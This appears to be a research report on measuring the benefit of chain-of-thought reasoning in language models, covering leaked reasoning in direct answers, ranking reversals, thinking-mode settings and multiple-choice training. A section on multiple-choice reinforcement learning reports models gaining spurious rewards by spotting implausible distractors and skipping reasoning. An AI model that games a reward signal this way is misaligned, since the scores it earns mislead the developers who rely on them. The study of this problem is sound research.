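Ariel's team tested 29 open-weight (downloadable) models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, then repeated the experiment with six larger models and Qwen4-Max. They switched off any built-in reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K, the MATH-500 competition problems with numerical answers, and the logic and language puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard. Only after finishing their other analyses did the researchers test their findings on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

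Each model answered every question in three conditions. In the first, the researchers asked it to think step by step. In the second, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the third, they forced a direct answer with their 16-token limit, which they raised to 64 on HotpotQA because some of its answers are long names. They used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied in wording and layout, and averaged the results so that they would not depend on one lucky phrasing.

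The share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens is called w. An evaluator can calculate it from answer lengths alone. Among the 29 models, w averaged 43% on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100%, so an average from other models is a poor predictor of w for the model under test.

The cut-off matches the length limit on forced answers. A lower cut-off would make w include replies that a model could also have given in the forced condition, and a higher one would exclude some replies that were too long for that condition. On GSM8K, raising the cut-off from 8 to 64 tokens lowers average w from 73% to 21%.

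A long answer doesn't necessarily contain reasoning. The researchers had a language model label each of 2,525 requested answers as a bare answer, an answer with extra text, or an answer with reasoning. Reasoning meant at least one step towards the answer that the question didn't state, such as a calculation or deduction. Repeating the options didn't count. At most 1% of short answers contained such a step, compared with 68% of long answers on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Multiplying the averages for BIG-Bench Hard suggests that models reasoned in about 14% of their replies, less than half of what w alone would imply.

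The wording of the request also affects the results. With no instruction about showing working, every model answered every GSM8K question at length. When instructed not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still wrote long answers a third of the time. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings, but requested accuracy exceeded it by 6.8 to 17.8 points with four of them. A published direct score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact request.

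Solved examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. Placing five GSM8K questions with bare answers before the real one cut w from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples appeared to lower accuracy by 5.7 points when the answer was requested but raised it by 2.9 points when it was forced. The models probably did worse with requested answers because they imitated the short answers and stopped reasoning.

### The corrected gain

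If w is known, an evaluator can estimate how far leaked reasoning has shrunk the reasoning gap. Let C be accuracy with chain of thought, R accuracy with requested direct answers and F accuracy with forced ones. Divide the questions into those to which the model gave a long requested answer (a share w) and those to which it gave a short one (a share 1 − w). With the subscripts L and S for the two groups, the gap measured with requested answers is exactly

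C − R = w(C_L − R_L) + (1 − w)(C_S − R_S)

Now suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers to the same questions, so R_L = C_L and the first term is zero. Suppose also that short requested answers are as accurate as forced ones, so R_S = F_S. Finally, suppose that reasoning adds as much on one group of questions as on the other, so C_S − F_S = C − F. The result is

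C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

Ariel's team call the right-hand side the *corrected gain*. It uses the gap found with forced answers to predict the gap an evaluator would find with requested ones. If a model never reasons when asked for the answer alone, w is zero and the two gaps should be equal. If it always reasons anyway, the predicted gap is zero, no matter how much the model depends on reasoning.

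The assumptions are only roughly true. When asked for the answer alone, models still answered some MATH-500 questions at length. They got 38.0% of those questions right, compared with 17.7% when forced and 46.9% with chain of thought, so the long answers captured about 70% of the benefit of reasoning. The third assumption is doubtful because models reasoned more often on harder questions. An evaluator who has kept the results for each question can avoid this assumption by calculating C_S − F_S directly. In Ariel's data, the direct calculation led to similar choices between models.

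The earlier Qwen4-Max results came from the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers. With w = 0.79 and C − F = 16.0 points, the corrected gain is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. That is close to the measured gap of 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9), so the long answers account for most of the difference between the two gaps. The table shows results for the same model on smaller samples of 100 questions per benchmark.

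| Qwen4-Max, thinking off | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, C (%) | 96.3 | 98.9 | 92.0 | 66.0 |
| Requested direct answer, R (%) | 94.9 | 95.5 | 84.0 | 63.5 |
| Forced direct answer, F (%) | 90.2 | 83.9 | 75.9 | 63.9 |
| Long requested answers, w (%; over 64 tokens on HotpotQA) | 76 | 76 | 39 | 1 |
| Gap with forced answers, C − F (points) | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
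| Corrected gain (points) | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Gap with requested answers, C − R (points) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

The judge read 80 of Qwen4-Max's long mathematics answers and found a reasoning step in every one.

### Choosing between models

The choice between requested and forced direct answers can also change which of two models appears to benefit more from reasoning. On GSM8K, chain of thought adds about 40 points for Mistral Large 3 and 39 for Llama 3.1 70B compared with requested answers, but about 41 for Mistral and 61 for Llama compared with forced answers. Among the 29 smaller models, switching between requested and forced answers reversed the order of 18% of model pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs.

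Some of these reversals were between models with nearly equal gaps, but not all. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had reasoning gaps that differed by more than five points whichever kind of direct answer was used, and 50 of those pairs still changed order. Replacing the forced gap with the corrected gain reduced the reversed pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The same thing happened with thinking mode. Eight of the models let the researchers turn thinking on or off, and they averaged 84.6% on GSM8K with it on. Their requested answers were right 56.6% of the time and their forced answers 43.1%, so thinking appeared to add either 28 or 41.5 points. In 11 of the 28 pairs of models, the kind of direct answer used for comparison changed which model gained more. Seven of the eight models came from the Qwen family, and a length limit cut off 11.4% of their replies with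 thinking on, so the figures may not apply to other models.

Some general claims about reasoning, such as that larger models gain more from chain of thought, also depend on whether answers are requested or forced. Ariel's team tested this claim on eight series of models, with the models in each series differing only in size. On MATH-500, it held in seven series with requested answers but only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested answers and all eight with forced ones.

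To measure how much accuracy is lost by ranking models on the wrong kind of answer, the researchers imagined a team that can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and gives it to those that seem to gain most. It asks the others to answer directly. If the team ranked its models by forced answers, it lost 8.8 points of accuracy per chosen model on GSM8K, 13.1 on MATH-500 and 3.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with ranking them by requested answers. This happened because it gave chain of thought to some models that already reasoned without being told to. The opposite mistake, ranking by requested answers and then forcing direct answers in use, lost 2.4 to 3.0 points on these benchmarks.

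A team that has only forced results can multiply each model's gap by 1 − w before ranking. On MATH-500, this left the team only 0.8 points per chosen model short of the best possible choice, instead of 13.2. On GSM8K, the shortfall dropped from 9.8 points to 2.4. Estimating w takes few extra runs, because on mathematics the w from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with the w from the full set.

A team choosing among models before it knows how they will answer can use a *split pilot*. Every model answers 100 questions with chain of thought, then gives a requested answer to 50 of them and a forced answer to the other 50, with the same split for all models. The team ranks the models by their average gain over all 100 questions. This takes no more model calls than a pilot using one kind of direct answer. Ariel's team judged each pilot by the larger of its losses under the two kinds of direct answer.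 On GSM8K, the split pilot lost 1.83 points per chosen model, compared with 2.78 for the better single-method pilot, and it also did better on the other three benchmarks. The average mixes two different gaps, so it is unsuitable for publication as a model's reasoning gap.

### How far this applies to multiple choice

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems without answer options. Lei and colleagues found less visible reasoning on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, so leakage may be a smaller problem for multiple-choice benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard is the closest match in Ariel's study, since many of its puzzles have lettered options. The order of model pairs changed about as often there as in mathematics, even when the researchers allowed only the listed answers in the forced condition. But working through steps helps with these puzzles, whereas many questions in a benchmark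 such as MMLU ask for facts.

The correction was also less reliable on BIG-Bench Hard. With strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the required format, the correction didn't reduce the number of reversals. With scoring that also accepts a right answer in the wrong format, it reduced them from 85 to 47 out of 378. Many short requested answers lacked the answer box. An evaluator should therefore account for formatting errors before using w to explain a difference in accuracy.

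On HotpotQA, the correction failed even with the more lenient scoring. Chain of thought added a median of only 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to reorder the models. Length was also a poor sign of reasoning. Only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, since many were just long names. A 64-token cut-off missed 87% of the answers that did contain one.

Reasoning often adds little on factual multiple-choice questions, as on HotpotQA. But a bare multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so extra text should be easier to spot. A model can still exceed 16 tokens without reasoning if it copies out a long option after its letter. Removing copied options before counting would deal with this, though Ariel's team did not test it. A model can also reason in fewer than 16 tokens, as in "not A or B, so C", and only reading the replies would catch that.

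### Running the check

For a multiple-choice benchmark, the check could go as follows:

1. Run the same questions with reasoning, with a request for the letter alone, and with a reply that the evaluator has begun. Keep the full replies and any count of hidden reasoning tokens.
2. Calculate w for the requested answers. State the cut-off and the exact wording of the request.
3. Read a random sample of short and long replies from each subject, and label them as bare answers, extra text or reasoning.
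4. Compare requested and forced accuracy on the questions with short requested answers, as described earlier, and then on those with long ones.
5. Report both direct scores, along with w and the share of sampled replies that contained reasoning.

A language model can do most of the reading in the third step. Ariel's judge, Claude Opus 5, cost $12.64 for the whole sample. It agreed with two human readers on 84% and 85% of the answers they checked, and the humans agreed with each other on 82%. Most disagreements were over whether extra text counted as reasoning, so the evaluator should write down a rule for deciding this before labelling starts.

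Suppose a model gets 82% with reasoning, 76% when asked for only the letter and 70% when forced to give only the letter, and w is 40%. The corrected gain is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points, close to the measured gap of 6, so leaked reasoning could explain most of the difference between the two direct scores. If w were only 2%, the corrected gain would be 11.8 points. Leaked reasoning would then be an unlikely explanation, and the evaluator should look at the lead-in and the formatting instead.

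Ariel's team found a real case of the second kind in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The model gave almost no long answers on GSM8K, yet it scored 40.2% when asked for the answer and 51.2% when forced to give one, even after the team accepted answers in the wrong format. A low w therefore doesn't guarantee that asking for a direct answer and forcing one are equivalent.

### Models that always have reasoning available

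These checks assume that an evaluator can turn off built-in reasoning, which many flagship models no longer allow. Anthropic's *Thinking* guide lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject requests to disable it. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists the same restriction for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's *Thinking* guide gives LOW as the lowest level for Gemini 4 Argon. Reasoning can still be turned off in some smaller models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, according to OpenAI's model guide. The table shows which settings were available in November 2026.

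| Developer | Model | Can an evaluator turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before the reply, and not at the two highest effort levels |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
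| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | No |

Evaluators are also losing the ability to force a direct answer. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests in which the evaluator has written the start of the reply, whether or not thinking is on. With Claude Haiku 5.5, an evaluator can switch thinking off and ask for a letter, but can't force the model to answer with one.

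A tight output limit is no substitute for checking whether the model reasoned, because hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. An evaluator who sets a limit of 16 tokens and marks empty replies as wrong could publish a very low "direct" score that does not reflect what the model knows.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, a reply of just the letter C doesn't show that the model answered directly, so w is misleading if the evaluator calculates it only from visible text. OpenAI and Google return a count of hidden reasoning tokens with each reply. By default, Anthropic's current models return a thinking block without its text, or no block if the model skipped thinking.

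All three companies' models may skip or shorten their reasoning on simple requests, so some replies will be direct answers. A direct score calculated from those replies alone would be too high as an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the model will probably have skipped reasoning on the easier questions.

An evaluator can still report accuracy at the lowest available setting, under a name such as "LOW thinking, letter only", along with the average number of hidden tokens. Subtracting this accuracy from the accuracy at a higher setting gives the gain from the additional reasoning, which may be much smaller than the full reasoning gap. The lack of a true direct score matters less for predicting deployed capability, because developers who build products on these models can't turn the reasoning off either.

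## Comparing models before and after reasoning training

Reasoning training can change a model's direct answers as well as its reasoned ones. Let D₀ and M₀ be a model's direct and reasoned accuracy before the training, and D₁ and M₁ the same two scores afterwards, all on the same multiple-choice questions. The reasoning gap has then grown by

(M₁ − D₁) − (M₀ − D₀)

An evaluator needs all four scores to calculate this, and most published comparisons give only two. Turning thinking on and off in one model gives M₁ − D₁, the gap after training, but doesn't show whether the gap was smaller before. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary model built from the same base gives M₁ − D₀, which contains two effects:

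M₁ − D₀ = (M₁ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₀)

The last bracketed term is the improvement in direct answers, and an evaluator who ignores it will attribute the whole difference to the chain of thought. When the comparison is between one generation of models and the next, the difference also reflects a new base model, new data and any other changes the developer made.

Thinking before answering seems to raise the scores of reasoning-trained models by a few points on most factual multiple-choice questions and by far more on problems with several steps. Sprague's team found a similar pattern in 2024 for models without this training. It is less clear whether the training widened the difference between the two gains.

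### One model with thinking on and off

Comparing a model with thinking on and off holds the most constant, because the weights and the questions stay the same. Schmidt (2026), in *ActuBench*, tested 50 models on 100 four-option questions about actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. Six models came in a standard and a thinking version, and the prompt required every model to reply with only a letter. Thinking added about 3.5 points on average and cost about two and a half times as much to run.

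Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for most of that average. It rose from 85% to 98%, so the other five pairs must have gained less than two points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points, which is two questions out of 100. The Opus gain is much too large to be luck. Opus got only two questions wrong with thinking on, so at most two answers changed from right to wrong. Even if two did, 15 changed from wrong to right, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

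Schmidt's choice of questions made the gaps look larger. He generated 200 and kept the 100 that the tested models most often got wrong. If both versions of Opus had answered all the discarded questions correctly, its gain over the full 200 would have been 6.5 points. But some of the "standard" versions probably reasoned too, which would make the gaps look smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the six models, has no setting that turns its thinking off.

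The gap also depends on the kind of answer a task requires. *PotARCin* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on several tasks built from the same collection of abstract grid puzzles. Without thinking, the model's score fell by 9.5 points on classification, presumably the task closest to multiple choice, by 20.9 on generating a grid under constraints, and by 22.7 on editing one. The scores without thinking come from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop on classification was clearly the smallest.

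The gap between scores with and without reasoning can be much larger on tasks without answer options. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) asked models to predict exactly what a program would print or what values it would hold partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning off. In contrast, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking made essentially no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks of manipulating characters in text, which the model already did almost perfectly. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when its prompt included one solved example.

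Gaps may be small on easier multiple-choice questions partly because the model settles on its answer before it writes much. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* examined DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU. On easier questions, the models often kept reasoning after their internal state already indicated the final answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) used two harder sets, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It cut chains of thought short at fixed points, gave them back to the models and measured the probability of each option. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more of their reasoning, mainly because of its relevant content. A benchmark's average gap therefore depends on its mix of questions, since a long chain of thought can be decisive for some and redundant for others.

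### When "off" still includes reasoning

A *hybrid model* is trained to answer both with and without thinking. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* used three benchmarks to compare one such model, Qwen3-8B, with the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. GPQA is the only one of these benchmarks that is multiple-choice.

| | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on (%) | 59.1 | 92.8 | 63.3 |
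| Qwen3-8B, thinking off (%) | 47.9 | 82.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | 30.2 | 59.9 | 6.7 |
| Mean tokens, Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 7,451 | 4,384 | 11,395 |
| Mean tokens, Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 1,365 | 958 | 4,062 |
| Mean tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 775 | 703 | 1,729 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,000 tokens per question on AIME, a mathematics competition. A language model judged a sample of its replies in this mode and found reasoning in 96% of those to GPQA questions. The 11.2-point gap on GPQA is therefore between long and short reasoning, and the gap between reasoning and no reasoning could be considerably larger. The paper attributes the long replies to incomplete control over the model, but its prompts may have contributed. Its example AIME prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step in both modes.

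*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes a bolder claim from a similar comparison. A Qwen model with four billion parameters had an accuracy of 77.1% with thinking on and 53.0% with it off, and the paper calls the 24.1-point difference the "pure contribution of CoT". But the model still wrote an average of 1,943 tokens with thinking off, so the difference probably underestimates that contribution.

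Leaked reasoning can also distort comparisons between subjects. Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B with thinking off still used explicit inference in 60% of its replies to science and mathematics questions in MMLU, compared with 4% of its replies to humanities questions. The difference between scores with thinking on and off is therefore likely to understate the effect of reasoning most in the subjects where reasoning helps most.

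### Two models from one base

A model with thinking off has still been through reasoning training, so it differs from the model that existed before that training. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its comparison of Claude with thinking on and off, since Anthropic doesn't release Claude's base model. Where a base model is available, researchers can train copies of it in different ways and compare the results.

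*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 mathematics answers with long reasoning, another on 80,000 without it, and a third on a mixture of the two.

| Training examples | MATH-500, thinking on | MATH-500, thinking off | AIME 2024, thinking on | AIME 2024, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning only | 86.7% | – | 33.3% | – |
| No long reasoning | – | 53.1% | – | 2.3% |
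| Mixture | 86.1% | 77.4% | 29.3% | 5.0% |

On MATH-500, turning thinking on in the hybrid copy appears to add 8.7 points, while the copy trained only on long reasoning scored 33.6 points higher than the one trained without it. Both figures are meant to measure how much long reasoning helps a model built on this base, but the second is almost four times the first. Most of the gap comes from the hybrid copy's high score with thinking off, when it still wrote nearly 3,000 tokens per question. On AIME it wrote far less with thinking off, and the two figures are much closer, at 24.3 and 31.0 points.

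The gap between the separately trained copies can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because their training answers also came from different sources. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers with long reasoning, while the others came from an existing collection.

In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by having a single teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer every training question twice, with thinking on and with it off. They used up to 1.3 million of these pairs to train two versions of each of five Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), one on the reasoning answers and one on the ordinary answers. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, half of them multiple choice. On mathematics in both formats and on general open-ended tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning came close to or matched a 14-billion-parameter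 model trained on ordinary answers. On general multiple-choice questions, which included part of MMLU, reasoning helped less consistently, and ordinary training remained competitive for the smallest models.

The team also varied the share of training questions with reasoned answers. Accuracy on general multiple-choice questions stopped improving once that share reached 25%, and accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics stopped improving at 75%. Accuracy on open-ended mathematics was still rising at 100%. An evaluator who tracked the training with a general multiple-choice benchmark could easily conclude that more reasoning data didn't help.

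Boizard's study is the best-controlled evidence here on multiple choice, but it doesn't compare reasoning with direct answers. Its teacher model was Qwen3-235B, which Lei's team found still reasoned visibly in 85.5% of its replies to MMLU's science and mathematics questions with thinking off. The "ordinary" students therefore probably learned from many worked solutions, which would make the differences smaller than if they had learned from bare answers. Boizard's team also used no reinforcement learning, so their results may not carry over to models whose developers rely on it.

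### Formatting and luck in training experiments

Training can separately affect how well a model finds an answer and how well it presents it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a case where formatting may explain most of the apparent benefit of reasoning. Before any fine-tuning (further training on the task), Qwen3 scored 2.69% without reasoning and 20.06% with it, a gap of 17.4 points. A copy fine-tuned to answer directly then scored 63.43%, and two copies trained by reinforcement learning to reason scored 65.94% and 67.49%, gaps of only 2.5 and 4.1 points.

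The score of 2.69% most likely reflects unreadable answers, as Kimi-K2.5's 3% on labelling texts probably did. Both kinds of training fixed that problem, so the gain from reasoning that remains is a better estimate of what reasoning adds to this task. The smaller gain doesn't show that training made reasoning less useful. Comparisons should therefore report the share of unreadable answers both before and after training.

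In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), models trained only on reasoning examples scored 6.9 points higher across 15 training runs than models given a second phase of about 59,000 examples without reasoning. But the models given the second phase left out the requested answer line on 33% to 40% of questions, compared with 2% to 12% for most of the others, so part of the gap came from failing to answer in the right form rather than from worse reasoning.

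The same paper warns against trusting a single pair of training runs. In one comparison, the two recipes differed by 6.3 points, which was within the variation between runs that differed only in their random seed. Many published before-and-after differences are no larger and come from one model of each kind. Testing on more questions doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the training.

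### Successive generations

The largest published differences tend to be between model generations. OpenAI's o1-preview beat GPT-4o, its non-reasoning predecessor, by 22 points on GPQA Diamond and 43 on AIME 2024. These figures may be enough for buyers, who have to choose between the two products as they are. But they don't show how much of the gain came from the chain of thought, because outsiders can't tell what else OpenAI changed.

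In the Qwen results above, Qwen3-8B with thinking on scores 29.0 points higher on GPQA than the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Turning thinking off lowers Qwen3-8B's score by 11.2 points, which still leaves it 17.8 points ahead. That remaining gap could come from a better base model, better training data or reasoning that leaked into the replies. Someone who saw only the older model's score and the thinking-on score might attribute all 29.0 points to thinking mode.

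Comparing different models can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) measured how well models give emotional support. Reasoning models scored about two points below ordinary ones, and the researchers at first concluded that reasoning training made models worse at a kind of warm restraint. They then made 11 comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off, found no effect, and retracted the claim. The second test shows only that turning thinking on does no harm. Reasoning training could still have made a model worse in both modes, and detecting that would require comparing two models built from the same base, one with reasoning training and one without.

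### Unequal limits, ceilings and leaked questions

When evaluators compare a model with thinking on and off, they often change other settings too. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) notes that a pilot for the benchmark used different output-token limits for the thinking and direct conditions. A limit that is too low penalises thinking, as it probably did for Qwen3-32B in Lei's experiment. Evaluators should raise the limit until it cuts off almost no replies, and report how many it still cuts off.

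Thinking settings with similar names also use different amounts of computation. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used the lightest available thinking setting from each of several providers, and the number of reasoning tokens per call varied greatly. Some of the difference in reasoning gap between companies' models therefore comes from how much reasoning each setting allows. Plotting accuracy against tokens for several settings of each model gives a fairer comparison than a single gap per model.

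Scores near 100% leave little room for improvement, so comparing gains in raw points can mislead. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives an example, using the benefit of taking a majority vote over eight answers. Voting added 3.5 points for four models with reasoning off and 1.1 points for four models with it on, but the reasoning models already scored about 95% or more. The paper reports each gain as a share of the *headroom*, the distance between the original score and 100%. Voting recovered 24.9% of the headroom without reasoning and 25.0% with it.

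An evaluator can apply the same calculation to the reasoning gap. A rise from 85% to 98% recovers 87% of the headroom, while a rise from 40% to 53% recovers only 22%, though both are gains of 13 points. Very close to 100%, one question can change the fraction a great deal. The calculation also assumes that every question has a correct key. In *ActuBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and keys with thinking on, and about one in six questions still carried a warning from the checking model after a repair attempt. If such keys contain mistakes, a thinking model may be more likely to make the same ones, which would raise its score.

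If test questions have leaked into the training data, the model may remember the answers and give them without reasoning. Leaks therefore tend to raise the direct score more than the reasoned one, which makes the gap between the two look too small. In a comparison between generations, a leak into the newer model's data raises both of its scores and looks like progress. Comparing two models trained from the same base is safer, as long as the leak is in the base and not in data used for only one of them, but even then the leak can reduce the room for improvement.

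### Predicting the score after training

Reasoning training is expensive, so developers would like to predict from a base model's direct-answer score how well it will perform afterwards. A proper test would score many base models from different families on direct answers, give them all the same reasoning training and check whether their ranking stayed the same. Boizard et al. trained five base models under the same conditions, but all five belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Larger models tend to do better both before and after training, so even a perfect correlation among these five would be little evidence that direct scores predict which of two similar-sized models will be better after training.

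Results from models that already have reasoning training suggest caution. In one part of the program-prediction study, each model made 120 predictions with reasoning on and 120 with it off.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.3% | 30.0% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek scores much closer to Qwen than to GPT-5.6 Sol. With reasoning, it is level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 53 points ahead of Qwen. Multiple-choice scores would probably spread differently, since guessing lifts weak models well above zero, which would also hide differences between them.

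The method used to get direct answers can also reverse predictions of how much models will gain from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested whether models with higher direct-answer accuracy gained more from chain of thought. For the same models on GSM8K, each extra point of direct accuracy went with 0.34 points more gain when the team forced direct answers, but 0.32 points less when they requested them. The study compared existing models using prompted reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

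In the study on forecasting research success, the model with the lower base score did better after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scored 12.80% without reasoning and Qwen3 scored only 2.69%. After both had learned to answer directly, Qwen3 scored 63.43% and Llama 3.1 scored 41.94%. This comparison covers only two models, and the training did not involve reasoning, but it shows that a low score caused by formatting can be a poor predictor of what a model will learn. If a model's direct score is near or below chance, a short trial of the actual training is likely to be a better predictor.

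### Does training on multiple-choice questions teach guessing?

Multiple-choice questions give reinforcement learning easily checked answers in subjects such as medicine and law, but the program that checks them rewards the right letter regardless of how the model reached it. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward *spurious* when the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. They model the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the right option as

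(1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight on blind guessing, and s is how often the model picks the right option for other reasons, such as the distractors being implausible. Suppose λ is 0.4 and s is 0.5. With four options, flawed reasoning earns a reward 40% of the time. Adding six more options without changing s lowers that only to 34%, while better distractors that halve s lower it to 25%.

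Guo's team tested this by training two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on versions of MMLU-Pro with different options. They estimated the strength of each distractor from how often a model chose it when answering incorrectly. The table shows accuracy on ten-option test questions.

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
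| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Four options | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| Two options, expanded to ten by the model itself | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

With the weakest distractors, the models also learned to write shorter replies and soon got many training questions right on every attempt. This fits the idea that they were learning to spot the implausible option. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on medical multiple-choice questions learned to skip the reasoning and answer immediately. Such training could shrink the reasoning gap without improving direct answers.

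Reading the responses gives more direct evidence. A language model checked several hundred pairs of responses for flawed reasoning, and people verified its judgements. The rate of spurious rewards was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. In a separate medical set, stronger distractors cut the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%. Multiple-choice training does reward lucky or lazy answers, but question writers have a good deal of control over how often this happens.

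The team also trained and tested each model on every combination of two, four, six, eight and ten options. Models performed best when the training and test questions had the same number of options. Performance fell as the numbers moved apart, even when the training questions had more options than the test questions. A gain on a ten-option benchmark after training on ten-option questions is therefore partly adaptation to the format. An evaluator who suspects this can retest the model with a different number of options.

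### Converting the questions to open ones

Some developers remove the options before training. *FEVO* (2025), which describes a model for finance, converted its multiple-choice questions into open ones to stop the model from exploiting the format. One question could also become several, each built around a different option. The final set had 32,000 questions.

Guo's team compared training on the original medical exam questions with training on versions converted in several ways. The figures below are averages over five medical benchmarks.

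| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original, with four options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Rewritten as open questions by a language model | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Options kept, distractors strengthened | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Conversion made almost no difference for Qwen2 and added about a point for Llama. Strengthening the distractors worked better for both. A language model wrote new distractors over seven rounds, and the researchers kept those that most often fooled the model under training. They had to screen out any that were the right answer under another name, such as thiamine for vitamin B1.

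These averages don't show whether conversion makes a model better at answering without options, because four of the five benchmarks are multiple choice and the fifth, PubMedQA, has yes, no or maybe answers. Models trained on questions with options had the advantage of a familiar format on most of the test, yet models trained on converted questions did as well or slightly better. A fairer experiment would test both kinds of model on the same questions with and without options, and compare the options gap as well as the accuracy.

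Free-form training can also do worse than multiple-choice training. *Asking like Socrates* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about satellite and aerial images, and reinforcement learning on free-form answers was unstable. Turning the same questions into multiple choice produced a smoother rise in reward and consistently better results. One likely reason is that a program can grade a letter more reliably than a free-form answer, so it marks fewer correct answers wrong and fewer wrong answers correct.

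## Measuring how much the answer options help

Blind guessing usually explains only part of an options gap. The rest comes from what a model does with the options while it reasons, as in this invented question:

> A shop raises the price of a coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 25%. The coat now costs £72. What did it cost at first?
>
> (A) £72 (B) £80 (C) £90 (D) £96

Without the options, a model has to work backwards from the final price. The two changes multiply the original price by 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, so the coat first cost 72 / 0.9 = £80.

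### Using the options to find the answer

A model that sees the options can eliminate some of them before solving the problem. In the coat question, the 25% cut applies to the higher price, so it takes off more than the rise added. The coat must therefore have originally cost more than £72, which rules out A. If the model then guesses at random among the other three options, its chance of being right rises from one in four to one in three.

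It can also substitute each option into the problem and see which one leads to £72.

| Original price | After the 20% rise | After the 25% cut |
|---|---|---|
| £72 | £86.40 | £64.80 |
| £80 | £96.00 | **£72.00** |
| £90 | £108.00 | £81.00 |
| £96 | £115.20 | £86.40 |

This way the model never has to reverse a percentage, which is the only hard step in the problem. Substitution works well for equations and many word problems, but it helps little with a question such as when a treaty came into force, because the stem contains nothing to check a date against.

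Options can also let a model choose the correct answer after calculating a wrong one. Suppose a model correctly works out that the price fell by 10% overall, then tries to undo the fall by adding 10% to £72. It gets £79.20, which would be wrong as a free-form answer. But the nearest option is £80, which is correct, so the model gets the mark if it picks the nearest option.

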